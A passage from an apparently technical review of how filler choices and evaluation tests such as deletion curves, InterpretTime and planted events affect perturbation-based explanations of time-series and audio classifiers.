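| Zero | The value zero, whatever it means on this scale | Zero may be a meaningful reading |
| The segment's own mean | A flat line at the same level | A model that uses the level seems to ignore the segment |
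| Training-set average | A typical value or an average recording | No real recording may look like the average |
| Random noise | A rough stretch without a pattern | The model may respond to the roughness |
| Blur | The same segment without its fast detail | Slow changes survive |
| Straight line between the ends | A steady drift | The drift may itself be evidence |
| Stretch of another recording | Whatever happened in the other recording | The stretch may contain evidence for some class |
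| Warped or rescaled segment | The same event at another speed or size | The score covers only speed or size |
| LIMESegment's background | The recording's steadiest rhythm | The rhythm may be the evidence |
| Generated values | What the rest of the recording leads one to expect | The generator may restore the evidence |

Most explainers for time series replace a removed segment with zeros, according to Meng, Wagner and Triguero (2023) in *Explaining time series classifiers through meaningful perturbation and optimisation*. Schlegel and colleagues, for example, focused on zero in their TS-MULE paper, although the software also offers a mean and an inverse. The meaning of zero depends on how the data was prepared. In a raw heart-rate trace, it means that the heart has stopped or the sensor has come off. Many pipelines standardise the data by subtracting the training average and dividing by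 the standard deviation, so zero means an average reading. Papadeas and colleagues compared zero with the training average, and their results are discussed below.

Whether zero is a non-informative value can depend on the class, although *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) describes it as one. Suppose a heartbeat classifier gives a flat line of zeros a probability of 0.95 for "normal" and gives the recording being explained 0.98. The segments' Shapley values then sum to only 0.03, so hardly anything in the recording seems to support "normal". The sum is small because the flat line already scores high, which running the model once on the flat line alone would reveal.

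The training-set average can be a single number or a separate average for each time step. If software has centred every heartbeat on its main spike, averaging each time step separately produces a smooth heartbeat. If the recordings start at arbitrary moments, the spikes fall at different times and average out to an almost flat line. The same setting therefore compares a segment with a typical beat in one dataset and with an almost flat line in another. An average also hides variety. If half the recordings rise at some moment and half fall, their average is level, even though there may be no level recording in the data.

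For images, Ademi and Noppel (2026) list constant colours, blurred patches and segment means as LIME's usual replacements. Bora (2024), in *SLICE*, proposes Gaussian blur because it keeps the altered images closer to the original. On a signal, a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ seconds multiplies the height of a wave of frequency $f$ by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}$$

Blurring a segment with $\sigma = 0.05$ s almost removes a 10 Hz oscillation but leaves a 1 Hz oscillation at 95% of its amplitude. A segment can therefore get a low score under blur even when the model uses it, if the model relies on the slow oscillation that remains.

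Noise has the opposite effect, because it adds fast detail. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) object to using noise in *Local Explanation Methods for Time Series Classification Models*, and give a country's electricity consumption as an example. A random stretch doesn't correspond to any way people use electricity, so it's hard to say what the model's response to it means.

A stretch copied from another recording is realistic within itself, but the segment's score depends on which recording is the donor. Replacing part of an ectopic heartbeat with a stretch from another ectopic beat may not change the prediction at all, while a stretch from a normal beat is more likely to change it. If donors are chosen at random, the mix of classes in the training set determines which comparison dominates. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) describes counterfactual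 explainers, which look for a small change that would alter the prediction. Some of these deliberately choose the most similar recording of a different class as the donor. This shows what would have to be different for the model to predict the other class, but the answer may change with the donor.

### Jumps at the edges

A constant filler rarely matches the signal's value at the edges of the gap. If the signal is 5 and the filler is 0, the altered copy drops by 5 where the gap begins and rises by 5 where it ends. Real signals may never change so abruptly. In audio, such a step is a click, which adds energy at frequencies the original recording may not contain.

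The number of jumps depends on which segments the mask removes. Ten segments have nine internal boundaries. If each segment has a 50% chance of removal, the signal switches between original and filler at an average of 4.5 of these boundaries, so an altered copy typically has four or five artificial jumps, while the original has none.

Suppose, for example, that a model outputs the largest difference between neighbouring samples, and the signal is flat at 5. If the filler is all zeros, the output is 0 for the signal and 0 for the filler alone, but 5 for every mixture of the two, because of the step where they meet. Removing one segment at a time gives every segment a score of −5, as if each were holding the output down. The Shapley values are all zero, because a segment raises the output by 5 when it is added first and lowers it by 5 when it is added last. Neither set of scores shows that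 the model was responding to steps created by the filler in almost every altered copy.

A straight line between the ends of the gap, one of LEFTIST's options, removes the jumps but leaves a corner at each end and an unusually smooth stretch in between. Fading from signal to filler also removes the jumps, but part of the original segment remains.

### Warping and rescaling a segment

Nguyen and colleagues alter a segment instead of replacing it. They use four transformations, and each tests a different property:

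- Warping stretches or compresses the segment in time.
- Scaling multiplies its values by a factor $k$.
- Noise is added to the original values, with a standard deviation set as a percentage of the signal's range.
- Slicing keeps only one stretch of the recording and moves it to the start.

In a dataset of hand movements, an actor either draws a gun or points a finger. In the example recordings, the value between samples 40 and 60 rises faster for the gun, so compressing or stretching that interval may change the predicted class. In a dataset of coffee spectra, Arabica and Robusta have similar shapes but different heights over some intervals, so scaling those intervals can test whether the classifier relies on height. Explanations based on these tests identify which change to a segment would alter the prediction, which is more specific than a score based on removal. But if a classifier depends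 on whether an event occurs and not on its speed, the event would get a low score under warping.

Scaling a segment by $k = 0$ is the same as filling it with zeros. In a linear model, a segment scaled by $k$ gets a score $(1-k)$ times its zero-filler score, so halving the values halves all the scores and keeps their order. A nonlinear model may respond quite differently to a heartbeat at half amplitude than to one replaced with zeros.

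Warping a segment can change the recording's length, which is again a problem for classifiers that need fixed-size inputs. For example, stretching 20 samples by half makes the recording 10 samples longer. Nguyen and colleagues say one can either adjust every altered copy to the same length or explain only models that accept different lengths. Trimming the end of a stretched recording removes part of the original signal, so part of the segment's score may be due to that loss rather than the stretching.

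### LIMESegment's steady background

Sivill and Flach ask how one can realistically perturb a time series, and LIMESegment answers by taking the filler from the recording itself. The idea is that a recording has a background that is present throughout and events that stand out against it. Removing a segment should remove the event and leave the background. The method, called Realistic Background Perturbation, has four steps:

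1. Apply a short-time Fourier transform.
2. Find the frequency that is strong throughout and varies least from frame to frame.
3. Convert this frequency alone back into a signal.
4. Copy that signal into each removed segment.

If the recording has a large constant level, the strongest and steadiest component may be the one at frequency zero, in which case the filler is close to a flat line. Richards reports that this background gave better results than noise and constants in the original experiments, which used fairly short, single-channel series. According to the University of Würzburg lecture, no theoretical analysis of the method exists.

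Richards applied it to week-long recordings from a smartwatch and inspected the filler for five channels:

| Channel | What the filler looked like |
|---|---|
| Stress | Irregular, much like the original |
| Heart rate | Mostly low, plausible for a person at rest |
| Steps | Some walking at all hours, including during sleep |
| Body battery (an estimate of energy level) | Rapid spikes, although the original is smooth |
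| Asleep or awake | Far from realistic, because the method treats a two-state record as a wave |

He concludes that different kinds of channel need different fillers. For a two-state record, he suggests switching each value to the other state. His explanations were poor overall. None stayed the same after he added a tiny amount of noise, and removing the top segment either hardly lowered the model's confidence or raised it. He had also changed the length of the recordings, the number of channels and the type of model, so we can't tell from these results how much of the problem came from the filler.

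LIMESegment's central assumption is that the classifier doesn't rely on steady components of the signal. If a classifier recognises a worn motor by a constant hum, LIMESegment may use the hum as background and copy it into every gap. The classifier would still label the altered copies as worn, so every segment would get an importance score close to zero.

### Why zero isn't silence in a log-spectrogram

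Audio networks often take in the logarithm of a spectrogram's energy, standardised separately for each frequency band. If $E_{b,t}$ is the energy in band $b$ at time $t$, and $\mu_b$ and $\sigma_b$ are the mean and standard deviation of its logarithm over the training data, the network receives

$$u_{b,t} = \frac{\log E_{b,t} - \mu_b}{\sigma_b}$$

A value of zero means that $\log E_{b,t} = \mu_b$, so the band is about as loud as in typical training music. Silence has a large negative value. Suppose a band's average log energy (to base 10) is −3, with a standard deviation of 1. A quiet moment with a log energy of −5 has an input value of −2, and replacing that value with zero multiplies the energy by a hundred. Zeros in every band amount to a steady hiss with the average spectrum of the training set.

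Mishra and colleagues are inconsistent about using zero as a filler. They first group it with the nearly silent fillers, but later warn that it may make the quieter regions of a log-scaled spectrogram louder.

### Five fillers for a singing detector

Mishra and colleagues ran the most direct test of how much the filler matters for audio. They trained the detector, a nine-layer convolutional network, on 61 songs from the Jamendo collection, and it had an error rate of 8.4% on the 16 test songs. It estimates whether someone is singing in the middle frame of an excerpt, using the 57 frames on either side as context. SoundLIME divided each excerpt into ten segments and reported the three with the largest weights. They compared five fillers: zero, the lowest value in the dataset, the lowest value in the excerpt, the excerpt's average value and standardised Gaussian noise.

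Before comparing fillers, the researchers had to make sure that random masks weren't causing the differences. They explained 400 excerpts from Jamendo and 500 from another collection, RWC, five times each with a zero filler. As in the 2017 SoundLIME study, they counted how many different segments appeared in the top three across the five runs. The explanations became stable at about 50,000 masks, where the median count was four, compared with three for perfect agreement.

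Ten segments have only 1,024 possible masks. With a filler whose values are fixed, running every mask once would have given the same explanation each time, with about a fiftieth of the computation.

Even with 70,000 masks, the explanations changed depending on the filler. Mishra and colleagues list the top segments for eight excerpts, two of which are shown here. Segments are numbered from 0 to 9, along the time axis for the first excerpt and along the frequency axis for the second.

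| Filler | Excerpt with singing, time segments | Excerpt without singing, frequency segments |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1, 4, 3 | 7, 8, 9 |
| Lowest value in dataset | 4, 7, 2 | 1, 2, 4 |
| Lowest value in excerpt | 5, 4, 2 | 5, 1, 0 |
| Average of excerpt | 5, 7, 8 | 7, 8, 9 |
| Noise | 1, 8, 2 | 1, 4, 2 |

In seven of the eight excerpts, no segment was in the top three for all five fillers. Across all eight, two fillers shared an average of 1.05 of their top three segments, while two random choices of three segments from ten would share 0.9 on average. So for these excerpts, changing the filler altered the explanation almost as much as picking segments at random would have. The most similar results came from filling with the lowest value in the dataset and the lowest value in the excerpt, which shared 1.9 segments, followed by zero and the excerpt's average, which shared 1.6.

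In a further check, Mishra and colleagues found that 70,000 masks gave stable explanations for every filler except the lowest value in the dataset. They dropped that filler and repeated the comparison of the other four on 1,800 excerpts. Filling with the excerpt's average again gave explanations closest to those from filling with zero, while the explanations from noise often shared no segment with those from zero. The agreement between zero and the excerpt's average makes sense if zero stands for the average loudness of the training music.

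These comparisons show that the explanations differ but not which filler is best. To test that, Mishra and colleagues built excerpts in which they knew where the singing was. They took 50 songs with separate vocal and instrumental recordings, cut each instrumental excerpt into ten time segments and replaced three random segments with vocals. Of the 2,000 excerpts, they kept the 656 in which the detector correctly found singing, and checked whether the three highest positive scores fell on the three vocal segments. Picking three segments at random would find all three vocal segments in 1 case out of 120, and at least two in 22 out of 120.

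| Filler | Found all three | Found at least two |
|---|---|---|
| Average of excerpt | about 34% | 83.7% |
| Zero | 23.9% | 80.8% |
| Noise | 18.4% | 80.0% |
| Lowest value in excerpt | 7.2% | 62.7% |
| Random choice | 0.8% | 18.3% |

All four fillers did far better than chance. Filling with the excerpt's average was clearly best at finding all three segments, but its lead nearly disappeared when finding two was enough. The filler closest to silence did worst on both measures. Near silence in the middle of a song is unusual, and the detector may respond to the gap itself.

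Mishra and colleagues caution that the vocal segments in these excerpts contained only a voice, whereas singing in the detector's training data almost always came with instruments. They expect this mismatch to make the detector's predictions, and therefore the explanations, less accurate.

The test also counts all three vocal segments as correct, although the detector only estimates whether there is singing in the middle frame. The detector may ignore a voice near the start or end of the excerpt, and a faithful explanation would then leave that segment out and fail the test. The paper proposes choosing a filler by its agreement with annotations, which assumes that the model relies on the annotated evidence. If the detector had learned to respond to drums instead, this procedure would favour whichever filler best hid the mistake.

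### Generated filler

Meng and colleagues argue that the fill should be realistic. Training on real signals doesn't determine how a classifier should respond to a heartbeat with a flat gap, because such an input is off-distribution, or unlike the training data. The output may then change because the altered signal is unusual, not because the segment is missing. This kind of flaw may be hard to see in a signal, whereas a grey square in a photograph is obvious.

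Their solution is a network that generates plausible values for the gap from the rest of the recording. To train it, they hide random time intervals in complete recordings and reward the generator for reproducing the hidden values. A second network tries to distinguish the completed recordings from real ones, and the generator also learns to fool it. To explain a prediction, they generate several versions of the gap and average the classifier's outputs. If $x_S$ is the part that remains and $\tilde x$ the generated part, the output with only $S$ present is

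$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x \sim p(\cdot \mid x_S)}\bigl[f(x_S, \tilde x)\bigr]$$

This is the expectation in Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP, which a single fixed filler only approximates.

To compare fillers, Meng and colleagues replaced 20% or 50% of the values in test recordings and measured how often a recurrent network still predicted the right class. Accuracy was generally higher with generated values than with zeros or noise. The exception was a dataset of insect sounds that was missing 57% of its values. The researchers had filled these with zeros before training, so zeros were already common in that classifier's training data.

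They take the higher accuracy as evidence that the generated inputs are close to real data. But accuracy would also be higher if the generator restored the removed evidence. They replaced values at random, so many gaps had intact neighbours from which the generator could reconstruct the missing values. The experiment can't distinguish between realistic inputs, which are good for an explainer, and restored evidence, which is not.

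A second experiment compared ordinary LIME, which filled removed segments with zeros, with LIME-G, which fills them with generated values. It replaced values in order of score, highest first, and counted how many replacements it took to change the predicted class, so a lower count is better. LIME-G did better on 11 of 20 datasets and worse on 9, and most of the differences were below 10%, even though the test used the same generator to replace values, which should have favoured LIME-G. Meng and colleagues also report that how well a generator reconstructs missing values had no significant influence on the final explanations. These results give little support to the claim that more realistic filler improves LIME's rankings.

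Their complete method did much better than LIME, but it also replaces LIME's regression with a search that narrows down large segments step by step. With the generator unchanged, this search reduced the average number of highlighted values from 69 to 38 on images of handwritten digits treated as time series. They show the generator's own contribution only in pictures, where filling the gaps with zeros or noise instead left highlighted points scattered over the empty background.

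### When realistic filler restores the evidence

A filler can be so realistic that it no longer removes anything. If a generator reproduces a segment exactly, the model's output doesn't change, and the segment scores zero however much the model relies on it. Meng and colleagues train their generator towards exact reproduction, and they count it as a success that the generated values are close to the originals. Richards proposes to judge a filler by how hard it is for a trained classifier to tell filled recordings from originals, but by that standard the best possible filler is the original segment.

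The risk is greatest when a signal repeats itself. In a recording of regular heartbeats, a good generator can restore a missing beat almost exactly from its neighbours. Every beat then scores close to zero, even if the classifier uses each one. If one beat is abnormal, the generator will probably replace it with a normal beat, so the abnormal beat gets a high score. With generated filler, a segment's score therefore measures what the segment adds beyond what can be predicted from the rest of the recording.

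*Explaining image classifiers* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) reports a related problem in photographs of birds. When a generator filled in the area of the bird, the bird disappeared and the picture looked realistic. When it filled in only the surroundings, feathers and beaks appeared in the background. LIME and SHAP create both situations, since some masks remove the main event and others remove nearly everything else. A generator that sees only the main spike of a heartbeat may invent the waves that usually accompany it.

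With generated filler, an explanation can even credit a segment that the model doesn't use. Suppose segments A and B always have the same value in real recordings, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model outputs A's value. Both are 1 in the recording being explained.

| Segments kept | Output with zero filler | Output with generated filler |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.5 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
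| Both | 1 | 1 |

When removed segments are filled with zeros, A's Shapley value is 1 and B's is 0, which matches what the model does. When they are filled with generated values, the generator uses B to fill in A as 1, so each segment gets 0.25. These equal values are wrong for someone checking whether the model uses B, but reasonable for someone who wants to know which parts of the recording carry the information behind the prediction, because B reveals A.

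Zero filler also has a weakness in this example, because it tests the model on recordings that never occur in real data, where A is 0 and B is 1. A model this simple gives sensible outputs for them, but a deep network might not.

Several newer methods try to keep inputs realistic in other ways. *TimeX++* (2024) describes an earlier method, TimeX, which keeps the filler but changes the classifier. TimeX trains a copy of the classifier on filled recordings until its outputs agree with the original's outputs on complete ones. This adapts the copy to filled inputs, but the explanation then partly describes the copy. *TimeX++* instead generates a new signal by minimising two distances, one between the generated and real data as a whole and the other between the new signal and a simply filled version of the recording. Minimising the second distance limits how much of the removed content the generator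 can restore, but it also keeps the new signal close to an unrealistic input.

The problem of off-distribution inputs remains open. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* still calls them a critical flaw of explainers that alter the signal, among which it includes explainers that use generative models. Nguyen and colleagues raise a different objection, that a generator doesn't let the user specify what changes. Warping a segment changes only its speed, whereas the user has to inspect a generated segment to see how it differs from the original.

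Inspecting the generated filler is also the best way to interpret a low score. If the filler contains the same event as the original segment, the score means only that the event was predictable from the rest of the recording. If the event is gone and the prediction doesn't change, the score is much better evidence that the model's prediction didn't depend on it.

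## How explanations of signals are tested

For most real recordings, nobody knows which moments a network relied on, so there is no known correct explanation to compare with. The usual tests replace the parts of the signal that the explainer scored highest and measure how the model's output changes. Other tests add known evidence to the signal in advance and check whether the explainer finds it.

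### Deletion and insertion curves

Suppose a recording has four equally long segments, and the model gives the predicted class a probability of 0.2 when filler replaces all of them. Restoring segment A adds 0.5, B adds 0.2, C adds nothing and D subtracts 0.1, so the complete recording has a probability of 0.8. The model is linear in the mask, so these four amounts are the correct scores.

A deletion test starts from the complete recording and replaces its segments with filler in order of score, highest first. An insertion test starts from filler alone and restores the segments in the same order.

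| Test | Start | A | then B | then C | then D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Insertion | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Each test's score is the area under its curve, with the horizontal axis running from 0 to 1. Here the areas are 0.25 for deletion and 0.75 for insertion. A small deletion area is good because it means the probability fell early, and a large insertion area is good because it means the probability recovered early. An explainer that wrongly put C first would get 0.425 for deletion and 0.575 for insertion.

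For a model that is linear in the mask, the areas under the deletion and insertion curves always add up to $f(x) + f(r)$, so the second test adds no information. The two tests give different information when segments interact. If either of two abnormal beats is enough for the prediction, the deletion curve stays high until both are removed, while the insertion curve jumps as soon as the first is restored.

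Deletion has a weakness: filler may lower the output wherever it goes, for example by creating jumps at the edges. Even a random order then produces a falling curve. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* describes how Šimić, Sabol and Veas dealt with this in 2022, by adapting a measure from image research. It runs deletion twice, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest up, and takes the average gap between the curves. Without the extra weight that Šimić and colleagues gave to the early steps, this is the degradation score:

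$$\mathrm{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl(p_i^{\text{lowest first}} - p_i^{\text{highest first}}\bigr)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability after $i$ replacements. In the example, replacing the lowest-scoring parts first gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, so the degradation score is 0.5. Damage that doesn't depend on where the filler goes cancels out. A score near zero means the ranking made no difference, and a negative score means the supposedly unimportant parts mattered more.

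### Filling in the opposite class

AUC Difference combines deletion and insertion, using filler values from another class. As Papadeas and colleagues describe it, the test averages the recordings of each class and chooses the average to which the model assigns the lowest probability of the class being explained. It swaps in values from that average a few time points at a time, then subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve. The best possible score is 1.

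In the four-segment example, the difference would be 0.5, but AUC Difference orders points by the absolute value of their scores. This puts D before C and lowers the result to 0.45, even though the explanation is exactly right.

Replacing a segment with data from another class ensures that the model assigns the altered recording to a different class, which replacing it with zeros may not do. It also changes what the test measures, because the replacement removes evidence for one class and adds evidence for another. A segment can therefore matter solely because the other class usually has a strong event there.

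A plain class average, like the training-set average, can blur events that occur at different times. Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa, in *Visual Explanations and Perturbation-Based Fidelity Metrics for Feature-Based Models*, aligned the recordings by dynamic time warping before averaging them. They tested explanations of a heartbeat classifier with changes centred on the original recording, the average of its own class, or the average of the opposite class. Changes centred on the class averages and proportional to the scores separated the explainers most clearly, although a test that separates explainers clearly can still rank them wrongly.

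### InterpretTime's two measures

Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Post-hoc Interpretability Methods in Time-Series Classification*, proposed the framework now known as InterpretTime. It replaces time points with random noise and measures the drop in the model's output relative to where it started:

$$\tilde S = \frac{f(x) - f(\bar x)}{f(x)}$$

where $\bar x$ is the altered recording. Only points with positive scores take part. The test replaces the top 5% of them, then 15%, and so on up to all of them, and plots $\tilde S$ against the share of the whole recording that it has replaced. After the last positive point, the curve continues as a horizontal line. The area under it is the AUCSE, and a larger area is better. Extending the line favours explainers that achieve a large drop with few positive points.

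In the four-segment example, replacing A gives a relative drop of 0.625, and replacing A and B gives 0.875. The test never replaces C or D, so the line stays at 0.875 and the area is about 0.70. An explainer that wrongly scored D at −5 would get the same area, because errors among the negative scores have no effect.

The second measure, the F-score, also checks the bottom of the ranking. If $a$ is the AUCSE and $b$ is the area when the lowest positive scores go first, then

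$$F = \frac{a(1-b)}{a + (1-b)}$$

The value is high only when the drop is large for the top-ranked points and small for the bottom-ranked points. The formula leaves out the factor of 2 in an ordinary harmonic mean, so the maximum is 0.5.

Turbé and colleagues also tried to ensure that a drop reflects lost information and not just an unusual input. They trained their networks on recordings with up to 80% of the values replaced by noise, in blocks of roughly one to seven time steps, so that the altered test recordings would resemble the training data. An earlier remedy, ROAR, removes the top-scored points from the training data and retrains the network, but Turbé and colleagues object that the retrained network may rely on different evidence from the network being explained.

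Adding noise during training can't help with an existing classifier unless someone retrains it. It is also a poor match for segment-based explanations, because replacing a 50-sample segment leaves one long gap, and training with short, scattered blocks of noise rarely produces such a gap unless most of the recording is already noise. Papadeas and colleagues left out the noisy training because it lowered the accuracy of classifiers that weren't neural networks, and tested with four different fillers instead.

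Turbé and colleagues compared six explainers on three networks and three datasets. Shapley value sampling had the highest AUCSE, or tied for it, in eight of the nine combinations. Kernel SHAP scored close to a random ranking in all nine and below it in four. Since both methods estimate Shapley values, the gap probably comes from sampling error. Each synthetic recording had six channels of 500 steps, so the explainers had to score 3,000 values separately. Grouping values into segments is meant to avoid this.

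Turbé and colleagues also checked whether the points' scores were proportional to their effects. If the top points hold 30% of the total positive score, replacing them should cause 30% of the drop from replacing every positive point. None of the explainers met this test consistently, so a point with twice the score didn't reliably have twice the effect. The researchers recommend reading the scores more as a ranking.

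### When the explainer and the test share a filler

Deletion tests and removal-based explainers both replace part of the signal with filler and record the change in the classifier's output. If they use the same filler, the test largely repeats the explainer's measurements.

For example, in the eight-sample model from earlier, $2x_3 - 2x_4 + x_7$, sample 3 had the highest score with a filler of 0, and sample 7 had the highest score with a filler of 3. The table shows how far the output falls when a deletion test replaces each explainer's top sample.

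| Filler in the test | Top sample of the explainer that used 0 | Top sample of the explainer that used 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |

In each test, the explainer that uses the same filler as the test does best. This holds for any linear model scored sample by sample, because each score then equals the drop in output when the filler replaces that sample, and replacing the highest-scored samples first makes the output fall as fast as possible. A good result shows that the explainer ranked the samples correctly for that filler, but it doesn't show that the filler was a sensible choice.

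Papadeas and colleagues explained a classifier of exercise movements with SHAP, using either zeros or the training average as background, and evaluated both versions with InterpretTime's F-score. Zeros scored higher when the test filled in an overall mean or standard normal noise, while the training average scored higher with local means or noise matched to the data. The ranking of the backgrounds therefore depended on the values the test filled in, though not simply on whether the background matched them.

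*Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects* gives a more dramatic example. The experiment compared five explainers on four UCR datasets with several fillers. These are the degradation scores of three of them for one network on the Wafer dataset:

| Filler in the test | Integrated gradients | Gradient SHAP | Feature occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.079 | 0.050 | 0.278 |
| Average of the preceding tenth | 0.054 | 0.067 | 0.058 |
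| Gaussian noise | −0.098 | 0.177 | −0.204 |

Feature occlusion, which itself works by replacing parts of the signal, was the best of the five explainers when the test replaced parts of the signal with zeros and the worst when it replaced them with noise. Either test alone would have led to the opposite conclusion from the other.

### Tests that work for only one class

The main finding of *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects* is that an average score can hide a test that fails for a whole class. To expose this, the researchers subtracted half the difference between the two classes' scores from the average. They had sampled 300 recordings per class, and with equal classes the adjusted score is simply the lower of the two class averages. The other average follows from it. For feature occlusion tested with zeros on the same type of network, this gives:

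| Dataset | Average over both classes | Lower class | Higher class |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.411 |
| FordB | 0.103 | 0.015 | 0.191 |
| Wafer | 0.278 | 0.016 | 0.540 |

For one class in each dataset, the test barely distinguished important points from unimportant ones. The paper suggests this is because networks learn to associate certain filler values with a class, like the earlier heartbeat classifier that classified a flat line of zeros as "normal".

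Experiments with constant fillers between −2 and 2 fit this account but don't prove it, since the explanations might also be worse for one class. On FordA and FordB, a filler of 0.5 often gave the best class-adjusted results, while negative fillers tended to make the scores negative. The same paper cites a comparison of 16 fillers by Schlegel and Keim, in which, for most datasets, no filler changed the predicted label of more than about 60% of recordings.

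Averages can also hide differences between individual recordings. An average score drop of 0.4 could mean a drop of 0.4 for every recording, or 0.8 for half of them and none for the rest. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) criticizes measures like the AUCSE for this and proposes plotting the whole distribution of score drops. Reporting each class separately matters even more for an imbalanced dataset such as Wafer, where about nine in ten test recordings belong to one class.

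### Planted events

Synthetic recordings avoid some of these problems because the researchers know where they put the evidence. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) uses them to check whether the results of deletion tests agree with the known location of the evidence.

Baer and colleagues trained two networks on each of eight datasets and explained their predictions with gradients, integrated gradients and feature occlusion. Each series had 150 steps of random noise with one pattern added at a random position: a raised level, a pulse, a sine wave or a ramp. Within each dataset, both classes contained the same kind of pattern. In four datasets the pattern was twice as tall in class 1, and in the other four it was 60 steps long in class 1 instead of 30.

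They scored the explanations in two ways. The first was the degradation score. The second compared the scores with the pattern's true position, using the area under the precision-recall curve, as in the tests of ShapeX. A random ranking gets an area equal to the pattern's share of the series, $P$, so they rescaled it:

$$\text{AUC-PR}' = \frac{\text{AUC-PR} - P}{1 - P}$$

This makes a random ranking score about 0 and a perfect one 1, for short and long patterns alike.

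The two measures often contradicted each other. Explanations of class 1 scored better against the known answer in seven of the eight datasets, while explanations of class 0 had better degradation scores in six. Across individual series, the correlation between the measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and class. Baer and colleagues conclude that deletion tests don't reliably show whether an explanation has located the features that distinguish the classes.

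The planted answer was not necessarily right each time they disagreed. Turbé and colleagues point out that a model may need only part of a planted pattern and may use information outside it. Baer and colleagues suspect that this happened with the raised level, where the scores seemed to concentrate on the edges. A faithful explanation that marked only the edges would miss nearly all the steps that count as correct.

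The datasets whose classes differ in pattern length have a similar problem. A 30-step wave differs from a 60-step one partly in the plain noise where the longer wave would have continued. The planted answer excludes that noise, so an explainer that correctly highlights it scores lower. This would lower the results for the class with the short pattern, which usually did worse.

A stronger design controls both the model's behaviour and the event's position. Le Nguyen and Ifrim do this with a hand-written program, and Haunschmid and colleagues do it with drum-detecting networks. Mishra and colleagues plant vocals, which controls only the position. A hand-written model may, however, be much simpler than the networks people want to explain. Baer and colleagues didn't test LIME or any explainer designed for time series, and suggest LIMESegment for future work.

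### Adversarial changes as the known answer

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. Since the change causes the new prediction, an explainer might be expected to find it. Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021), in *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*, tested this using a singing detector with an error rate of about 11.5%.

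Their version of LIME cut each spectrogram excerpt into 20 blocks, five in time by four in frequency. It sampled 8,192 masks and filled removed blocks with the mean. In a first, easy experiment, they drew shapes on spectrograms of music without singing until the detector reported singing. LIME's top three blocks correctly marked the drawings.

They then used an attack that adjusts a recording in many small steps while keeping the overall change slight. It changed the prediction for 60.5% of excerpts when applied to the waveform and 28.4% when applied to the spectrogram. For each kind of attack, they selected 20 excerpts on which it had succeeded from each of 16 test songs, half with singing and half without.

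One experiment tested whether LIME had found the cause of a prediction that changed after an adversarial change to the input. The adversarial change was divided into the same 20 blocks that LIME had ranked, and only the parts in LIME's top three blocks were added to the original excerpt. If those blocks explained the new prediction, the label should flip again.

| Original and new label | Attack on the waveform | Attack on the spectrogram |
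|---|---|---|
| No singing, changed to singing | 53% | 41% |
| Singing, changed to no singing | 21% | 32% |

Choosing the blocks where the change was strongest flipped the label more often than choosing blocks by LIME score, for almost any number of blocks. Using every block with a positive LIME score flipped 44% to 91% of labels, while using the same number of blocks with the strongest change flipped 55% to 99%.

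A change spread over the whole excerpt might be hard to locate, so they also selected excerpts where altering one, three or five blocks was enough to flip the label. When only one block was altered, LIME ranked it first in fewer than half the excerpts, though a random choice would be right only 5% of the time. The surrogate's $R^2$ was barely higher when LIME was right than when it was wrong, so a user couldn't have spotted the failures from the quality of the fit.

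Praher and colleagues conclude that explainers like LIME can't reliably detect the regions that matter most unless those regions are rather obvious, and that judging explanations by whether they look reasonable leads people to accept wrong ones. The second conclusion is better supported than the first, because an adversarial change acts in combination with the rest of the excerpt.

Suppose the detector reports singing when the probability exceeds 0.51. Block A contributes 0.40 and block B contributes 0.05, so the total is 0.45 and the label is "no singing". An attack on block B adds 0.08, which raises the total to 0.53 and changes the label to "singing". If the filler contributes nothing, the correct scores are 0.40 for A and 0.13 for B. LIME would be correct to rank A first, but the test would count this as a failure because it looks for the block that changed the prediction, whereas LIME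 explains the whole output. Using the original excerpt as the filler would make LIME explain the change instead, and B would then score 0.08 and A zero.

Interaction between blocks makes the mismatch worse. The attack tunes its change to the complete excerpt, but if each block has a 50% chance of removal, only about 2% of LIME's altered copies keep 15 or more of the 20 blocks, and the change may have no effect in the rest. The results are therefore a good reason not to use LIME with a mean filler to find out why a label flipped, but weaker evidence about how well it explains ordinary predictions. Praher and colleagues cite an image experiment by Göpfert and colleagues, who confined adversarial changes to selected regions and found that LIME recovered them better than the other explainers did.

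### Whether people understand the explanations

None of the tests described so far involves people reading the explanations. Baer and colleagues note that user studies assess usefulness directly but take so much time and money that researchers mostly rely on computed measures while developing a method.

The user studies described in earlier sections give only partial evidence on whether words, instruments or change-point segments help people understand a model better than equal-length windows do. Guillemé and colleagues looked at whether people understood fixed windows. The other studies collected preferences and ratings, which can't establish a difference in understanding.

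A more informative study would explain the same predictions to separate groups of people, using a different kind of segment for each group. Participants would then predict the model's output for a recording with one part altered. Their answers can be checked against the model's actual output, so a convincing but wrong explanation would lower a group's score.

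## How the number and length of segments change the explanation

Deletion tests score an explanation sample by sample, so they can compare explanations that use different segments. With equal-length windows, choosing the number of segments also fixes their length, but change-point methods can produce the same number of segments with very different lengths.

Even for a linear model, segment length can change which part of a recording ranks first. Suppose a recording has 100 samples. A spike at samples 31–34 adds 0.1 per sample to the output, a plateau at samples 61–80 adds 0.03 per sample, and the rest adds nothing.

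| Window length | Score of the window with the spike | Highest score on the plateau | Top window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.15 | samples 31–35 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | samples 31–40 |
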